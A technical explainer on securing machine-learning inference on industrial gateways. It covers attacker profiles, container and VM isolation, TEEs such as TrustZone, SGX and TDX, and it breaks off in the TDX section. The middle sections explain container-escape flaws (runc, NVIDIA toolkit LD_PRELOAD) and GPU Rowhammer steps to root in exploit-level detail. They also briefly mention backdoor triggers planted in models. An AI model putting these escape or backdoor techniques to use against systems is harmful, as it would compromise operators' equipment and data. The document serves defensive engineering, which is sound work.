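# Running AI inference on edge and gateway devices in manufacturing and energy: what trusted execution environments and workload isolation protect against

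## What runs on an industrial gateway, and who would attack it?

An industrial gateway is a computer at a plant or substation that links machines and their controllers to other networks. Manufacturers and energy companies increasingly also use gateways for inference, which means running a trained machine-learning model on new input to get an output. For example, a model can use a pump's vibration readings to estimate when a bearing will fail. Anyone who has the model's architecture and its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can copy it. The gateway's location makes this a security problem, because a model that took years to develop sits on a small computer, often in an unguarded place and often on premises that don't belong to the model's owner.

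Workload isolation keeps programs on one device from reading or disturbing each other. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-enforced area that shuts out the rest of the device's software, including its operating system. Attestation is a signed report of what a device has loaded, which a remote party checks before trusting the device. How useful these protections are depends on who is attacking and what they want.

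### Controllers, gateways and their models

Gateways belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes, as opposed to office IT. The US standards institute's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (NIST, 2023) describes the control loop as the basic unit of OT. In a control loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the reading with a target and calculates a correction, and an actuator such as a valve or a breaker carries it out. Loops repeat every few milliseconds or every few minutes, depending on the process. In a factory, the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC). At pipeline stations and substations, it is often a remote terminal unit (RTU), which also reports to a distant control centre by radio, cable or satellite.

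The gateway sits above these controllers. *An Edge-Computing Based Industrial Gateway For Industry 4.0 Using ARM TrustZone Technology* (Gupta, 2024) describes a prototype and the tasks a gateway has to perform. It must collect data from the PLCs in industrial protocols such as Modbus, filter it, separate confidential data from the rest, and exchange data with supervisory systems, cloud applications and outside companies. These tasks require connections both to the PLCs and to the other systems, which would also be useful to an intruder.

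Engineers commonly sort OT by the Purdue model, which runs from the machinery at Level 0 up to the company's offices at Levels 4 and 5. In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and seven partner agencies published guidance on AI in OT that matches established and potential AI uses to these levels.

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
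| 0: Field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: Local controllers | PLCs, RTUs | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a known safe state |
| 2: Local supervisory | Supervisory control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
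| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Manufacturing execution systems, historians (databases of past readings) | Predictive maintenance from aggregated data, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: Enterprise | Business and office systems | Language models and AI agents for workflows, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive models. Large language models are mostly used in the offices, where they may process data exported from the plant. The gateway has no row of its own. Gupta places it between Level 1 and the levels above, so a model on a gateway typically does Level 2 or 3 work on hardware beside the machines.

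### Why run the model on site?

Latency, usually the first reason given for running models near the equipment, is a good reason to put a model inside a PLC but hardly matters for failure prediction. NIST notes that some systems need computation as close as possible to sensors and actuators so that control actions happen on time. In the agencies' worked example, however, the model should detect generator failures 30 days in advance, so a half-second delay from using a distant data centre would make no difference.

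Bandwidth is a better reason in some places. According to Burckhardt Compression's *Predictive maintenance*, the company collects up to 25,000 data points per second from each compressor it monitors. At two bytes a point, that is 400 kilobits per second for one machine. Gupta gives a range of 25 to 186 kilobits per second for upstream traffic over a private wireless network in grid distribution, so the raw data would not fit on such a network, though it would fit on an ordinary 4G connection. Machu (2025), in *Automated anomaly detection and lifetime prediction for reciprocating compressors*, describes a device that the equipment maker Hoerbiger attached to a 4.5-megawatt hydrogen compressor at a fertiliser plant in Kota, India. The device preprocesses the sensor data on site and sends them continuously by 4G modem to Hoerbiger's cloud, where the analysis runs. Burckhardt's early-warning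 product also relies on cloud analysis. Plenty of failure prediction therefore does not need a model on the gateway.

The remaining cases are those where the connection is unreliable or the data may not leave the site. The agencies advise operators to ask whether a vendor's product can work on the premises, or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. They also warn that pressures, temperatures and flow rates can give insight into what an organisation is doing, and that operators may not want a vendor to train models on this data. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on phones and other edge devices, also gives security, privacy, latency and bandwidth as the reasons for local inference. Local inference keeps the data on site but requires the model to be sent there.

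### A compressor maker's gateway in a customer's plant

Suppose a compressor maker sells a large hydrogen compressor to a chemical plant and installs a gateway beside it, in a cabinet to which the plant's staff have the key. The gateway reads cylinder pressures, vibration and valve temperatures, and a model on it estimates how long the valves, piston rings and packings will last. It sends the estimates to the plant's control room and a short summary to the maker's service centre. The gateway runs Linux on an ordinary processor, with a small accelerator (a processor specialised for neural networks) to speed up the model, and it also hosts a few of the plant's own programs.

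The example is invented, but its only major difference from the installation in Kota is the model's location. Machu describes that installation as a "black box" that needs only a power supply from the customer.

The compressor maker owns the model, which it trained on failure records from machines at many customers. A rival manufacturer or an independent repair firm would want that model. The maker also wants accurate sensor readings, because its warranty obligations may depend on how the plant ran the machine. It has reason to distrust the plant, which could hide an overload, and anyone else with access to the gateway.

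The plant operator wants the compressor to keep running, the warnings to be accurate, and its process data to stay private. Its distrust of the maker is just as reasonable, because the maker sells spare parts and earns more when customers replace them early. The maker also probably serves the plant's competitors, and its gateway is an externally controlled computer inside the plant's OT network.

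The third party is the integrator, the engineering firm that connects the gateway to the plant's systems and keeps remote access for maintenance. It may hold passwords to a dozen plants, which makes it a target itself. It needs those passwords to stay secret and reliable records of who changed what, since either of the other two parties may blame it when a prediction is wrong.

Designs for secure gateways often treat the plant as the party to protect. Gupta's adversaries are hackers, malware, impostors and knowledgeable insiders, and the prototype lets outside service providers read and write only non-confidential data. The list omits the plant's owner, which makes sense when the owner's data are what needs protection. A model owner has to add the plant's owner to the list, because this customer can unplug the gateway, carry it to a workshop and keep it there for months without breaking a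 lock.

At least one customer in the wind industry has stolen its supplier's software. The Chinese turbine manufacturer Sinovel bought control software and components from the US company AMSC and accounted for about 70 percent of its revenue, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Chinese Wind Company Charged With Corporate Espionage*. *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, a 2018 U.S. Department of Justice press release, reports that in March 2011, with more than $800 million in contracts outstanding, Sinovel persuaded the head of automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary to download the source code for software that regulates the flow of power from turbines to the grid. Sinovel then ran the stolen software in turbines in Massachusetts. The court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million. The case is strong evidence that a customer can have a motive to steal software, but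 weaker evidence about attacks on gateways, because Sinovel got the code through an employee and no protection on the turbine would have stopped it.

### What there is to protect

The example gateway has five assets to protect: the weights, the plant's process data, the keys, correct results, and continued operation. The plant operator and the model owner rank these differently. The operator follows the order NIST describes for OT security, which puts safety first and typically places integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality. The model owner would put the confidentiality of the weights first. These priorities can conflict. For example, a gateway that erases its keys when someone opens the case protects the weights but stops making predictions. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who can trigger such a response on purpose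 can shut the device down.

The agencies warn that readings used to train or update a model may remain in it in statistical form long after the readings themselves would be of interest. If the compressor maker tunes its model on this plant's data, someone who steals the weights may also learn something about the plant.

A gateway's keys decrypt the model, prove the gateway's identity and open the connection for remote maintenance. They are more useful to an attacker if the manufacturer put the same key on every gateway, because a key extracted from one then works on all the others.

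A false "healthy" reading can let a valve fail in service, and a false alarm can stop a sound machine or lead the operator to buy parts it doesn't need. Keeping the model's weights secret does not prevent these errors, because an attacker can still fool the model with manipulated input. Oesch and colleagues therefore treat confidentiality and correct results as independent goals. Research on defences has favoured protecting the model owner's intellectual property. Among the papers Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about a quarter of those on attacks and half of those on defences concerned theft of intellectual property. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker crafts to make a model err, were the subject of roughly a third of the attack papers and none of the defence papers.

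Continued operation means keeping both the gateway and the compressor running. If the gateway fails, the plant should lose only its early warnings, provided the compressor can fall back on conventional controls, as the agencies advise.

### Why encrypted storage is not enough

Data at rest are in storage, data in transit are moving over a network, and data in use are in memory while a program computes with them. Encrypting the first two is routine. The weights in the example pass through all three states. The maker sends a new version of the model over an encrypted connection, and the gateway saves it as an encrypted file. At start-up, a program fetches the key, decrypts the file and writes the weights into main memory, where the processor or accelerator reads them for each prediction. The weights stay there unencrypted for as long as the gateway runs, which may be months, and anyone who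 can read that program's memory can copy them without the file or the key.

The key is also hard to protect, because a gateway has to restart after a power cut with nobody there to type a password. The device must therefore store either the key or the means of getting it.

*THEMIS* (2025), a method for marking ownership of models inside phone apps already on the market, first has to extract the models, some of which are encrypted. Its tool does this without breaking the cipher. It traces the running app's calls, picks out those tied to the encrypted model and captures the data objects involved. The software situation is the same on a gateway whenever the person who controls the operating system also wants the model.

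Confidential computing aims to protect data in use. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines it in *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) as computation in a hardware-based, attested TEE. The consortium adds that the technology does not stop all physical attacks and depends in part on the physical security of the data centre. The example has no data centre, and the plant operator controls any guards and cameras.

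The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must be correct for a security claim to hold; a flaw anywhere in it can undo the claim, as the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). If the claim is that a model's weights stay secret on an ordinary gateway, the TCB includes the processor, the start-up firmware, the Linux kernel with all its drivers, the software that separates programs from one another, and the program that loads the model. In practice, one must also trust everyone with an administrator's password. A TEE is meant to shrink the TCB to the processor, its firmware and the code inside the protected area.

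The root of trust is the hardware or fixed code at the bottom of the TCB, from which all other checks start. It might be a short program, permanently written into the chip, that verifies the signature on the first piece of software the gateway loads. That software verifies the next piece, and so on up to the model. No earlier step verifies the root, so everyone who relies on the gateway has to assume that the chip's manufacturer made it correctly.

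ANSSI also observes that processor vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks, and attacks by the manufacturer or its suppliers, from the threats they claim their confidential-computing products resist. ANSSI was writing about cloud servers, where the person with physical access works for a hosting company, but with an industrial gateway that person is the customer.

### Five attackers

Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory define four attacker profiles by the access each requires. They treat supply-chain compromise as a separate scenario, which makes five profiles if the supply chain is counted as an attacker. They also ask that any security claim state the attacker's budget, including the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment available, and the number of captured devices. A claim that a device is secure against someone who has physical possession of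 it means little without knowing how long that person has.

The *query attacker* chooses inputs and observes the outputs the device is designed to give. An engineer at the plant could replay recorded sensor signals into the example gateway, note the predicted lifetimes, and train an imitation model on the pairs. This attack, called model extraction, requires no break-in. The same access lets someone search for readings that make a leaking valve appear to be in good condition.

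The *software attacker* controls an application, a driver or the operating system outside the protected area. On the example gateway this could be malware, an intruder with the integrator's stolen password, or the plant's own administrator. Without a TEE, an attacker who controls the operating system can copy the weights from memory, read the process data, falsify the predictions or wipe the device. The intruders who reached Polish energy sites were software attackers.

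The *attacker holding the device* can read its storage chips, connect to debug ports, measure its power use and electromagnetic emissions, and attempt limited fault injection, which means disturbing the chip's voltage, clock or surroundings so that it computes wrongly or skips a check. This attacker could be a thief at a remote station, the buyer of a scrapped gateway, or the plant operator, who has the most time. NIST puts the life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years or more, so a gateway installed today may face techniques that nobody has published yet. Oesch and colleagues note that possession does not automatically give control of what runs inside a TEE, and some faults can be triggered by software alone, so the attacker profiles can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. The plant operator can be a query attacker, a software attacker and the attacker holding the device at once.

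The *laboratory attacker* can also strip the packaging from a chip and place probes on its circuits. This takes specialised equipment and skill and may well destroy the gateway. A rival manufacturer might still find the attack worthwhile if the chip contains a key that works across the whole fleet, or if the weights would save it years of collecting failure data.

The *supply-chain attacker* tampers with the chip, the firmware, the gateway's software or the model before delivery, or obtains the keys that sign them. In the example, someone at the gateway's manufacturer could add a hidden account to the firmware, or someone with access to the training process could plant a trigger that makes the model report a failing valve as healthy. Either change would pass signature checks. The compressor maker is also part of the plant operator's supply chain, and the operator can't see what else is inside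 the sealed box that protects the maker's model.

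## What do containers and virtual machines keep apart?

Suppose the compressor maker's gateway runs three programs. The maker's model estimates how long the valves will last. A protocol converter reads pressures and temperatures from the PLC and passes them to the model and the control room. The plant has also installed another firm's energy tracker, which records the compressor's electricity use and shows it on a web page. A software attacker finds a flaw in that page and takes over the tracker. The model's weights are stored unencrypted in the same memory chips the tracker uses, so workload isolation has to keep the attacker from reading them.

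Every kind of workload isolation relies on an underlying layer to enforce it, and whoever administers that layer can read all the workloads. On the example gateway, the plant may well be the administrator. In *Confidential Edge Computing*, the Siemens researcher selvamarul warns of both "privileged" and "co-located" attackers. Containers and virtual machines can stop a co-located attacker, who starts from a neighbouring program, but they don't protect against a privileged one.

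Isolation also leaves permitted connections open. An attacker who takes over the protocol converter can feed the model false readings and, if the converter has write access, send commands to the PLC, all without escaping the converter's container or virtual machine.

### Processes and containers

Linux already separates ordinary programs. Each running program, or process, has its own virtual addresses, which the processor translates into locations in physical memory using page tables. Only the kernel may change these tables, so the energy tracker has no address that leads to the weights. File permissions also keep it out of the model's files, provided the two programs run under different user accounts. To get past these protections, the attacker needs a careless permission, a flaw in the kernel, or a flaw in a program that runs as root, the administrator account, which can read the memory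 of every process.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of a shared system. Linux builds containers mainly from two features, namespaces and control groups. Namespaces give the group its own process list, file system and network interfaces, so a program in the tracker's container can't see that the model is running. Control groups cap the processor time and memory the group can use, which stops a runaway program from using up what other programs need.

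All the containers still share one kernel, and each can send it hundreds of kinds of request. A flaw in how the kernel handles any request the tracker can make could give the attacker access to all three workloads. The root user outside the containers sees their contents as ordinary processes and files.

Attackers can also target the software that sets up containers. On most systems this is runc, which Docker and Kubernetes rely on. It usually runs as root, and it handles files from the container's image, the package that holds the application and everything it needs.

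### The container escapes of 2025

In November 2025, a runc maintainer disclosed three flaws that each let a container take over the host (Sarai, 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*).

CVE-2025-31133 involves files under /proc, through which Linux exposes kernel settings. One of these files, core_pattern, can name a program for the kernel to run whenever another program crashes. That program runs outside all containers, with full privileges on the host. To hide sensitive files, runc mounts the container's own /dev/null, an empty device file, over them. An attacker who replaces /dev/null with a link to core_pattern at the right moment causes runc to make core_pattern writable. The attacker can then write the name of their own program to core_pattern, trigger a crash, and gain root on the gateway.

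CVE-2025-52565 works the same way with the container's console device. CVE-2025-52881 redirects the writes that runc makes while it prepares a container. This can disable AppArmor or SELinux, the access controls that many administrators rely on as a second barrier. It can also crash the machine or open the route through core_pattern.

The fixes, more than 20 patches, are in runc versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Sarai also lists settings that would have helped before the fixes. With user namespaces, root inside the container is an unprivileged user outside it, so the container can't write to the dangerous files in the first two attacks. Running runc without root privileges blocks most of the redirected writes. The developers of LXC, another container system, regard containers without user namespaces as fundamentally insecure and don't treat escapes from them as security bugs. It seems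 sensible to regard such containers as insecure on a gateway too.

A containerized model that uses a GPU needs another piece of privileged software, such as the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which makes the GPU and its driver libraries available inside the container. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that gives an attacker root on the host and takes three lines in an image's build file to exploit. The toolkit uses hooks, which are programs that run with privileges on the host while the container starts. kidbomb's *CVE 2025-23266* explains that one type of hook inherits environment variables from the container image unless the configuration prevents it. These can include LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load a chosen library into a program before any others. A malicious image can set LD_PRELOAD to its own library, so that the privileged hook runs the attacker's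 code. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists the fixed versions as 1.17.8 of the toolkit and 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters.

None of these escapes needed a kernel flaw, but all of them required influence over how a container starts. The firm that supplies the tracker's image has that influence, as does anyone who can slip a changed image into its updates, but an attacker who has only taken over the tracker's web page normally doesn't. If a plant installs other companies' containers, where the images come from therefore matters as much as the container settings.

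### WebAssembly modules

Tsiatsikas and colleagues give WebAssembly as their example of software isolation for models on edge devices. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browser makers developed for web pages. A runtime translates a module's instructions into processor instructions and confines the module to its own block of memory. The module can't make requests to the kernel directly and can only call functions that the runtime provides, such as one that returns the latest pressure reading.

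An attacker who controls a module must find a flaw in the runtime's translation of the code, or in one of the functions the runtime provides, to escape it. The attacker then gains the rights of the runtime's process, so it makes sense to put the runtime in a container too. Whoever controls the runtime, or the kernel below it, can read everything in the module.

The protocol converter suits this arrangement well because it needs only a few functions. The model fits less well if it uses the accelerator, because the runtime must then offer a function that passes work to the accelerator's driver, and the weights end up in memory that the module's boundary doesn't cover.

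### Virtual machines and fixed partitions

A virtual machine has its own kernel. The hypervisor maintains a second set of page tables, which translate the guest's physical addresses into real memory locations. If the tracker runs in its own virtual machine, an attacker who exploits the runc flaws gains control of only that machine's kernel. To get further, the attacker must break through the hypervisor or the software that emulates the guest's disk and network card. This is usually a much smaller target than a full Linux kernel, but each guest needs extra memory.

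The hypervisor's administrator can still read every guest's memory. If the plant holds the administrator password, moving the model from a container to a virtual machine does not protect the compressor maker against the plant. Confidential virtual machines, a form of TEE, are meant to prevent this access.

Ordinary hypervisors move guests between processor cores and may let several guests take turns on one core. This can delay control software, which has to finish its calculation on time in every cycle. A partitioning hypervisor instead assigns each guest fixed cores and memory at start-up. On a four-core gateway, it might give one core and 256 megabytes of memory to a real-time control program, and everything else to Linux and the three workloads. The hypervisor needs no scheduler because no two guests share a core, so it is small enough to inspect closely.

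An attacker with root in the Linux partition would have to break the hypervisor to reach the control program. But the hypervisor adds no separation between the model, the converter and the tracker unless each runs in its own partition. Anyone who can change the partition plan or replace the hypervisor at start-up controls the whole device.

### Devices that read memory themselves

The page tables described so far restrict only the processor's cores. Network cards, disk controllers and accelerators copy data to and from main memory on their own, which is known as direct memory access (DMA). Without further protection, a program that gains control of such a device can use it to read another container's memory or overwrite the kernel.

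The input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) closes this route by translating the addresses that devices use and blocking access to any memory that the operating system or hypervisor has not allowed each device to reach. A hypervisor depends on the IOMMU when it assigns an accelerator to one guest. Many machines have the IOMMU turned off. According to Schneier in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, the usual BIOS settings leave it disabled.

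Programs that share an accelerator also need to be kept apart inside it. NVIDIA GPUs can let programs take turns, or run them at the same time through a service called MPS. In both cases the driver gives each program its own GPU page tables. Some GPUs, mainly server models, can also be split into separate instances (MIG). A small NPU may have no comparable hardware, leaving its driver alone to keep one program's weights away from another's. Drivers are large and privileged, and researchers have used flaws in the drivers for Mali and Adreno GPUs, which are common in phones, to gain control of the kernel from an ordinary app.

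### Rowhammer on GPUs

Page tables are stored in memory chips, which hold each bit as a small electric charge in cells arranged in rows. Opening one row many thousands of times in quick succession drains charge from neighbouring rows, and a bit can flip if enough charge drains before the chip's regular refresh. This attack is called Rowhammer, and researchers have used it against processors' main memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended it to a GPU, where the flipped bits ruined a model's accuracy.

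In April 2026, three groups used such flips to take over the whole computer: Hu, Brown and colleagues in *GDDRHammer*, Wan, Guo and colleagues in *GeForge*, and Lin, Yan and colleagues in *GPUBreach* (2026). All three attacks start with an ordinary program that has permission to use the GPU. The main steps are similar:

1. The program finds rows in GPU memory where hammering reliably flips a bit.
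2. It allocates and frees memory in a pattern that leads the driver to place the program's own page tables in those rows.
3. It hammers the neighbouring rows until a flipped bit redirects a page-table entry to memory that the program can write to.
4. It now controls part of its own page tables, and can point them at any location in GPU memory.

Each page-table entry also has a field that selects between GPU memory and the computer's main memory. An attacker who changes this field can read and write main memory through DMA. Hu and colleagues' attack took 63 seconds on average to reach this point. Both their attack and GeForge require the IOMMU to be off for this step.

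GPUBreach gets past the IOMMU by writing only to memory that the IOMMU lets the GPU use. The GPU has to exchange messages with its driver, so the IOMMU must let it write to the driver's message buffers. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver used values from such buffers without checking them. In one, the driver reads the number of pieces from a message and copies that many into a space that holds 16. If an attacker sets the number to 17, the copy overwrites the data after that space, which the attacker can use to get root. Every driver version they tried, from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, had this weakness. They propose that the driver check everything it receives from the GPU.

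On the example gateway, this would expose most of the assets at once. Lin and colleagues copied the weights of a language model from GPU memory and recovered a secret key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's math library while it was in GPU memory. This change cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent, while their running times changed by less than 7 percent. Checking the weights would not have detected the attack, because it left them intact.

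The standard advice was to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the memory repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. On these GPUs, ECC uses about 6 percent of the memory and slows some work by up to 10 percent. It stopped the April attacks, whose bit flips were too sparse to defeat it. In September, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported hundreds of times more flips per gigabyte than the best earlier attack. With ECC on, the new attack crashed an RTX A6000 about once an hour, and every crash stopped all programs on the GPU until it was reset. The attack also gained root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on, using a rare triple flip that ECC treated as a single flip.

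| Attack | Authors | GPUs with bit flips | Defeats ECC? | Gets root with the IOMMU on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | Hu and colleagues | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards | No | No |
| GeForge | Wan and colleagues | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | No | No |
| GPUBreach | Lin and colleagues | RTX A6000 | No | Yes |
| GPUThor | Lin and colleagues | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Yes, on the A6000 | Yes |

Hu and colleagues also hammered eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, a newer generation, and saw no bit flips. The GPUBreach team found none on a laptop RTX 3080 or an L4 server card, although their attack on the driver worked on both when they simulated the flips.

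The GPUs tested were all desktop, laptop, workstation or server products with dedicated graphics memory, and none were industrial modules. The results apply directly to a gateway built from an industrial PC with one of these cards, but not to a compact module such as NVIDIA's Jetson, where the processor and GPU share low-power memory (LPDDR). However, researchers have also flipped bits in several generations of LPDDR, and an earlier attack, Grand Pwning Unit, did so from a phone's GPU. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that as few as 4,800 row openings can flip a bit in LPDDR4, compared with roughly 11,000 in the graphics memory they attacked. It is not yet known whether the new techniques work on industrial modules.

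With ECC on, the search for usable bit flips on the A6000 took about four days. That would make an attack on a rented cloud GPU expensive, but it matters little on a gateway that runs unattended for months. The search should be noticeable, since it keeps the GPU busy and triggers error corrections. According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA recommends watching for ECC errors, unexpected resets and memory rows that the GPU has taken out of service. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared research computing in the United States, warns that a driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem and advises administrators to check that the IOMMU is enforcing its limits.

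The simplest defence on the example gateway is to give only the model access to the accelerator. The converter and the tracker don't need it, and a program that can't use the GPU can't hammer its memory. This protects the compressor maker from the plant's other suppliers, but the plant is still exposed to the compressor maker, whose sealed model container would have the access that these attacks require.

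### Keeping a control task on time

Programs that can't read each other's memory can still slow each other down. Such delays matter little on the example gateway, which only makes predictions, but some plants also run control software on such computers to avoid needing a separate controller. A control task that reads a sensor and adjusts a valve every millisecond has to finish within that millisecond every time, not just on average.

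Processor cores usually share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A neural network reads all or most of its weights for each prediction, and if the weights are larger than the cache, they push out the control task's data. The task then has to fetch its data from main memory, where its requests wait behind the model's. If an accelerator reads the weights directly from main memory, it adds to the queue even when the cores are idle.

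Some of these delays come from the memory chips themselves. A memory bank can have only one row open at a time. In the graphics memory that Hu and colleagues studied, at least 46.75 nanoseconds must pass between opening two rows in the same bank, compared with about 4 or 5 nanoseconds for rows in different banks. Two programs that repeatedly need different rows of the same bank therefore slow each other down, even if they run on separate cores and in separate virtual machines.

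Suppose a control task makes 5,000 reads per cycle, one after another. The reads take 50 microseconds in total if each takes 10 nanoseconds from the cache, and 0.5 milliseconds if each takes 100 nanoseconds from main memory. If a busy model slows each read to 250 nanoseconds, they take 1.25 milliseconds, and the task misses its deadline. These figures are illustrative. The real ones depend on the chip, the model and the control program, so an integrator has to measure the task's worst-case time with the model running at full load.

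Control groups limit processor time and memory size, but not use of the shared cache or memory bandwidth. A partitioning hypervisor that assigns fixed cores and memory areas doesn't by itself prevent competition for them either. Some processors can reserve part of the cache for one core, and some hypervisors can pause a core that has made too many memory requests in a given period. An accelerator that fetches its own data needs a separate limit, because limits on the cores don't apply to it.

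A software attacker can cause the same effect on purpose. A simple loop in the tracker's container that writes to a large block of memory may be enough to delay a control task on another core. The attacker doesn't need to escape the container or exploit a kernel flaw, and the container's access controls can't distinguish the loop from a program using its own memory normally. If a missed deadline could damage the compressor or hurt someone, the control task belongs on a separate PLC.

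## How does a trusted execution environment shut out the operating system?

Whoever administers the gateway can still get at the compressor maker's weights inside a container or virtual machine. A TEE adds a check that the administrator's kernel can't switch off. The kernel still starts programs, allocates memory and schedules processor time, but the hardware enforces a separate record of which software may use each part of memory.

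To compare the designs, suppose the plant's administrator loads a malicious driver into the gateway's kernel. The driver finds the physical address of the model weights, adds a page-table entry that maps to it, and tries to read them. On a gateway without a TEE, the read succeeds.

### TrustZone on application processors

TrustZone divides an Arm device into two worlds, as Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) explains. Linux and its applications run in the normal world. The secure world runs a much smaller operating system, often the open-source OP-TEE, and a few trusted applications for jobs such as managing keys. Both worlds use the same processor cores, which switch between them.

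Each physical address has a secure and a non-secure version. Software in the normal world can only produce non-secure addresses, whatever it writes in its page tables, while software in the secure world can produce both. When a core requests data, a signal on the bus marks the request as secure or non-secure. Ordinary memory chips don't check this signal, so chip designers put a filter in front of them, the TrustZone Address Space Controller (TZASC). It holds a list of memory regions and the world each belongs to, and only secure software can change the list. Arm's TZC-400 filter supports up to nine regions. Microchip's *TrustZone Address Space Controller (TZC-400)* documents its use in a commercial processor.

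The driver's read goes as follows:

1. The page tables translate the driver's address into the physical address of the weights, but only into the non-secure version.
2. The core looks in its cache. The weights may be there because the model has just used them, but the cache labels every entry as secure or non-secure, so the request finds no match.
3. The request goes out on the bus with a non-secure mark.
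4. The TZASC finds that the address lies in a secure region and blocks the request. The driver gets an error or zeros.

To get a prediction, Linux has to call the secure world with an instruction named the secure monitor call. This switches the core to its most privileged level, where a small program called the secure monitor runs. The monitor saves the normal world's registers, loads the secure world's, changes the bit that sets the current world, and resumes execution in the secure world. Software has to save and load the registers because the two worlds share most of them. A mistake in the monitor could therefore leave secrets in a register where Linux could read them.

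TrustZone protects secure software from normal software, but not the other way around. Secure software can read and write normal memory, so a compressor maker with code at the right privilege level in the secure world could inspect the plant's own programs, and the plant couldn't use Linux to stop it. In practice, the compressor maker may not be able to run code there. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) notes that device vendors usually reserve the secure world for their own services and keep third-party code out. A model owner who wants to use TrustZone therefore has to design its own gateway or reach an agreement with the company that signs the gateway's firmware.

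Accelerators and other devices that read memory on their own must also attach a security mark to their requests, but Arm explains that many can't. The chip's designer can either fix such a device permanently to one world or let secure software choose its world at start-up. An accelerator fixed to the normal world can't read weights in secure memory, which limits how much a model in the secure world can gain from it.

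Gupta's prototype of an industrial gateway uses TrustZone and OP-TEE and runs on QEMU, a program that emulates an Arm processor. The prototype shows that the software can work together, but it doesn't test the filter or bus of a real chip.

### TrustZone-M on microcontrollers

Microcontrollers are the small chips inside smart sensors and simple controllers, and some are powerful enough to run a vibration model with a few thousand weights. In TrustZone-M, Arm's version of TrustZone for these chips, the world a core is in depends on the address of the code it is running. The core is in the secure state when it runs code from secure memory. This removes the need for a monitor program to manage the switch, according to Embedded Computing Design's *How to get a handle on TrustZone for ARMv8-M software development*.

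Two attribution units determine which addresses are secure. The chip's designer builds the Implementation Defined Attribution Unit (IDAU) into the hardware, while secure software programs the Security Attribution Unit (SAU). According to Arm's *TrustZone Technology Microcontroller System Hardware Design Concepts* (2023), the stricter setting applies if the two differ. The SAU can therefore make a non-secure region secure, but it can't make a region non-secure if the IDAU marks it as secure.

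Normal code can enter the secure side only at a Secure Gateway (SG) instruction, which works only in memory marked "non-secure callable". Without this marking, normal code could also enter at any data in secure memory that happened to have the same bit pattern as an SG instruction. Silicon Labs' *TrustZone Basics* adds that normal software can jump to the entry points in this callable region but can't read or write the region.

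On a microcontroller, the attribution units mark the address in the driver's read as secure, and the core raises a fault before the request reaches the memory. The attacker might instead try a DMA controller, which copies data without involving the core. Its requests must pass a gate in front of each memory, which blocks non-secure requests for secure blocks and returns either an error or zeros. The protection would fail if normal software could program a controller whose requests counted as secure, because the controller would then copy the weights into normal memory. Arm's guide prohibits this combination, but the chip designer and the secure start-up code must enforce the rule.

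### SGX enclaves

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single application, called an enclave, instead of creating a second world for the whole device. The compressor maker could put the decryption key, the weights and the code that uses them into an enclave and leave everything else in an ordinary Linux program.

The processor sets aside some memory for enclaves and keeps a table that records which enclave owns each page and the virtual address where the page belongs. The kernel still chooses which page an enclave gets and writes the page tables, but the processor checks every translation against its own table. If a driver tries to read an enclave's page, the processor returns all ones because the read comes from outside any enclave. If the kernel swaps two of an enclave's pages, the recorded addresses no longer match and the access fails.

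An enclave can read the rest of its own program's memory but not the memory of other programs, so the plant exposes less memory to the protected code than it does with TrustZone. The enclave still depends on the kernel for files, network traffic and sensor readings. Encryption and signatures can protect the files and traffic, but the kernel can change an unsigned pressure reading from the PLC before the enclave receives it.

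### Confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine protects a whole guest, including its kernel. The compressor maker could move its existing Linux system and model into one with few changes. The hypervisor still provides memory and processor time, so each design must let the hypervisor assign pages but prevent it from using them afterwards. Here, the malicious driver runs in the host, beneath the protected guest.

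Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) put Intel-signed software, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the guests. The module keeps a table of every page's owner and maintains the page tables for each guest's private memory. These page tables are called the Secure EPT, and *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes them as encrypted with the guest's own key. The hypervisor controls a separate Shared EPT for buffers the guest uses to exchange data with the outside. To add private memory, the hypervisor has to call the module, which checks the page's owner before creating the mapping. The driver has no access to the guest's key, and if it reads a private page, it gets zeros.

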